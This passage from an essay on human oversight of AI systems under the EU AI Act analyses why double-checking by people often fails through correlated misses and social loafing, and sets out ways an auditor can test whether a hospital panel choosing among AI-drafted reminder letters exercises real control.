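Other parts of Article 14 require overseers to be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. One person reviewing outputs may not manage all of that. *Judges-in-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) examines what would happen if courts gave this oversight role to the judges who use AI decision support, and concludes that the task is too big for them alone.

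#### What the second checker adds

Suppose each checker misses 10% of false matches. If their misses are independent, both miss the same one 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the misses have a correlation *ρ*, the probability for a miss rate *p* is

both miss = *p*<sup>2</sup> + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *ρ* = 0.5, both checkers miss a false match 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of the time. If the first checker misses a false match, the second misses it 55% of the time instead of 10%, perhaps because the two faces look alike.

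| Correlation between misses | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checkers miss | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 10% |

Adding checkers doesn't easily fix this. If the chance of a miss varies between cases according to a beta distribution, a common model for such data, nine checkers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 would all miss 1.4% of false matches, which is more than two independent checkers would both miss.

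Requiring both people to confirm also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches and their errors are independent, the pair rejects 19% of them. That is probably acceptable for face recognition, where acting on a false match is usually worse than missing a true one. For the hospital's letters, a similar veto would delay a good letter by a day or two.

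### When everyone relies on someone else

The calculation so far assumes that a checker works as hard in a pair as alone, but people often don't. *Diffusion of responsibility* is when each person feels less responsible for a task because others share it. Psychologists call it *social loafing* when people then put in less effort than they would alone.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which people did several tasks at once, including monitoring and cross-checking an automated process, either alone or with a partner. Partners who expected only a team evaluation made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. Even their combined result was no better than that of one person working alone.

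The same drop would wipe out the benefit of the second checker in the example. Someone who catches 90% of false matches working alone would catch 67.5% as part of a pair, and so miss 32.5%. Even if their misses were independent, two such people would both miss 10.6% of false matches, slightly more than the 10% missed by one person working alone. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss 21.5%.

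Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* found the same pattern among 36 people running a simulated chemical plant. Having people check one after the other doesn't solve the problem either. In a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey, people who checked chemical products after a nearly faultless colleague checked less and less over time, and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

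A machine can have the same effect as a colleague. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot was right until the last quarter of the task, when it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while those working alone found 4.2.

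Both groups took their time and looked at almost all of each board. The researchers suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the cursor but paid less attention to what it revealed. If so, a log of two separate checks, which may satisfy the AI Act, can't establish that two people paid attention. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use "algorithmic loafing" to mean following a machine's recommendations without thinking them through.

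Workplace evidence is no more encouraging. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found only nine quantitative studies outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. None showed two people detecting errors better than one. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that hospital nurses may carry out over 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks are fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behavior influences the second, and such checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

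In *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, nearly half of the nurses surveyed agreed that two colleagues sometimes make the same error during a double-check, and 28% said the check was often a superficial routine. Only 7% thought there were too many checks.

These results seem to contradict the radiology studies, in which groups of five clearly outperformed one radiologist. The groups probably did better because Wolf and colleagues combined readings from people who had worked alone and believed that their own decision counted. Real panels can get closer to those conditions. When Cymek told partners to expect feedback on their individual performance, each partner found about as many failures as someone working alone, and the pair did better than one person. Checking separately seems to help as well. In *Independent versus collaborative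 double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people look for misrouted trains in pairs, and those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together.

### What an auditor can test

To test whether the hospital's panel has any control over the outcome, an auditor can first give the same drafts to a second panel and compare how the two panels order each pair. Checking only whether they choose the same letter is too strict when several drafts are close. The auditor should then brief a third panel differently, for example by telling its members that the letter is for patients who read little English. If that panel makes the same choice even though a plainer draft was available, the judges are probably not responding to the hospital's reasons.

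Another test is whether the panel's choice beats a random pick from the set, since a panel that does no better than chance has no useful control over attendance. The hospital sends the chosen letter to half of its patients and sends each of the others one of the 16 drafts, picked at random. If nine judges raise attendance by 2.3 percentage points, as in version B, the hospital needs about 4,500 patients in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. That is most of a year's reminders, and the gain varies from set to set, so the auditor should pool results from several choices.

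Neither test shows whether the panel can refuse a whole set of draft letters, so the auditor should also count how often it has done so. No refusals in 50 sets would suggest that the true refusal rate is below about 6%. The letters may have been good, or the judges may have lacked the authority or time to refuse. An auditor can tell these explanations apart by submitting a set in which every letter is unacceptable.

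Planting a bad proposal among good ones tests whether the judges are paying attention. Hospitals do something similar in training. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which staff prepared an opioid dose in a room full of deliberate errors. Only 55% noticed that the patient had a documented allergy, and 60% noticed that the names on the wristband and the record didn't match. Participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check.

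For the reminder letter, the auditor could plant drafts with a wrong phone number or without the line about blood thinners, and make sure that none of them is sent. A small number of planted drafts gives only a rough estimate of the panel's detection rate. If the panel catches 18 of 20, its true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 20, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. The planted errors should also resemble the AI's own mistakes, since a panel that spots a garbled phone number may still miss a plausible false claim.

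Plants also show whether judges miss the same things. If two judges each miss 10 of 100 plants, they should have about one miss in common if their misses are independent, and five or six if the correlation is 0.5. Plants also give each judge an individual record, the kind of feedback that restored people's effort in Cymek's experiments.

Finally, the auditor should find out who is responsible for the letter and interview that person, who should be able to explain what the AI was asked for, what the drafts had in common, why the winner beat the runner-up, and what would have led the hospital to reject the whole set. The auditor should then compare the answers with the scores and reasons the judges wrote down at the time, because people can invent convincing reasons for a choice after the fact.

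This test can fail even when every judge did well. If the hospital averages scores, the winning letter may be one that none of the nine judges ranked first, so each can truthfully tell a patient that they preferred another. Someone therefore has to take responsibility for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin remains accountable for the outcome. A manager who sends whichever letter has the highest average is accountable in the same way, and she needs to know that before she signs.
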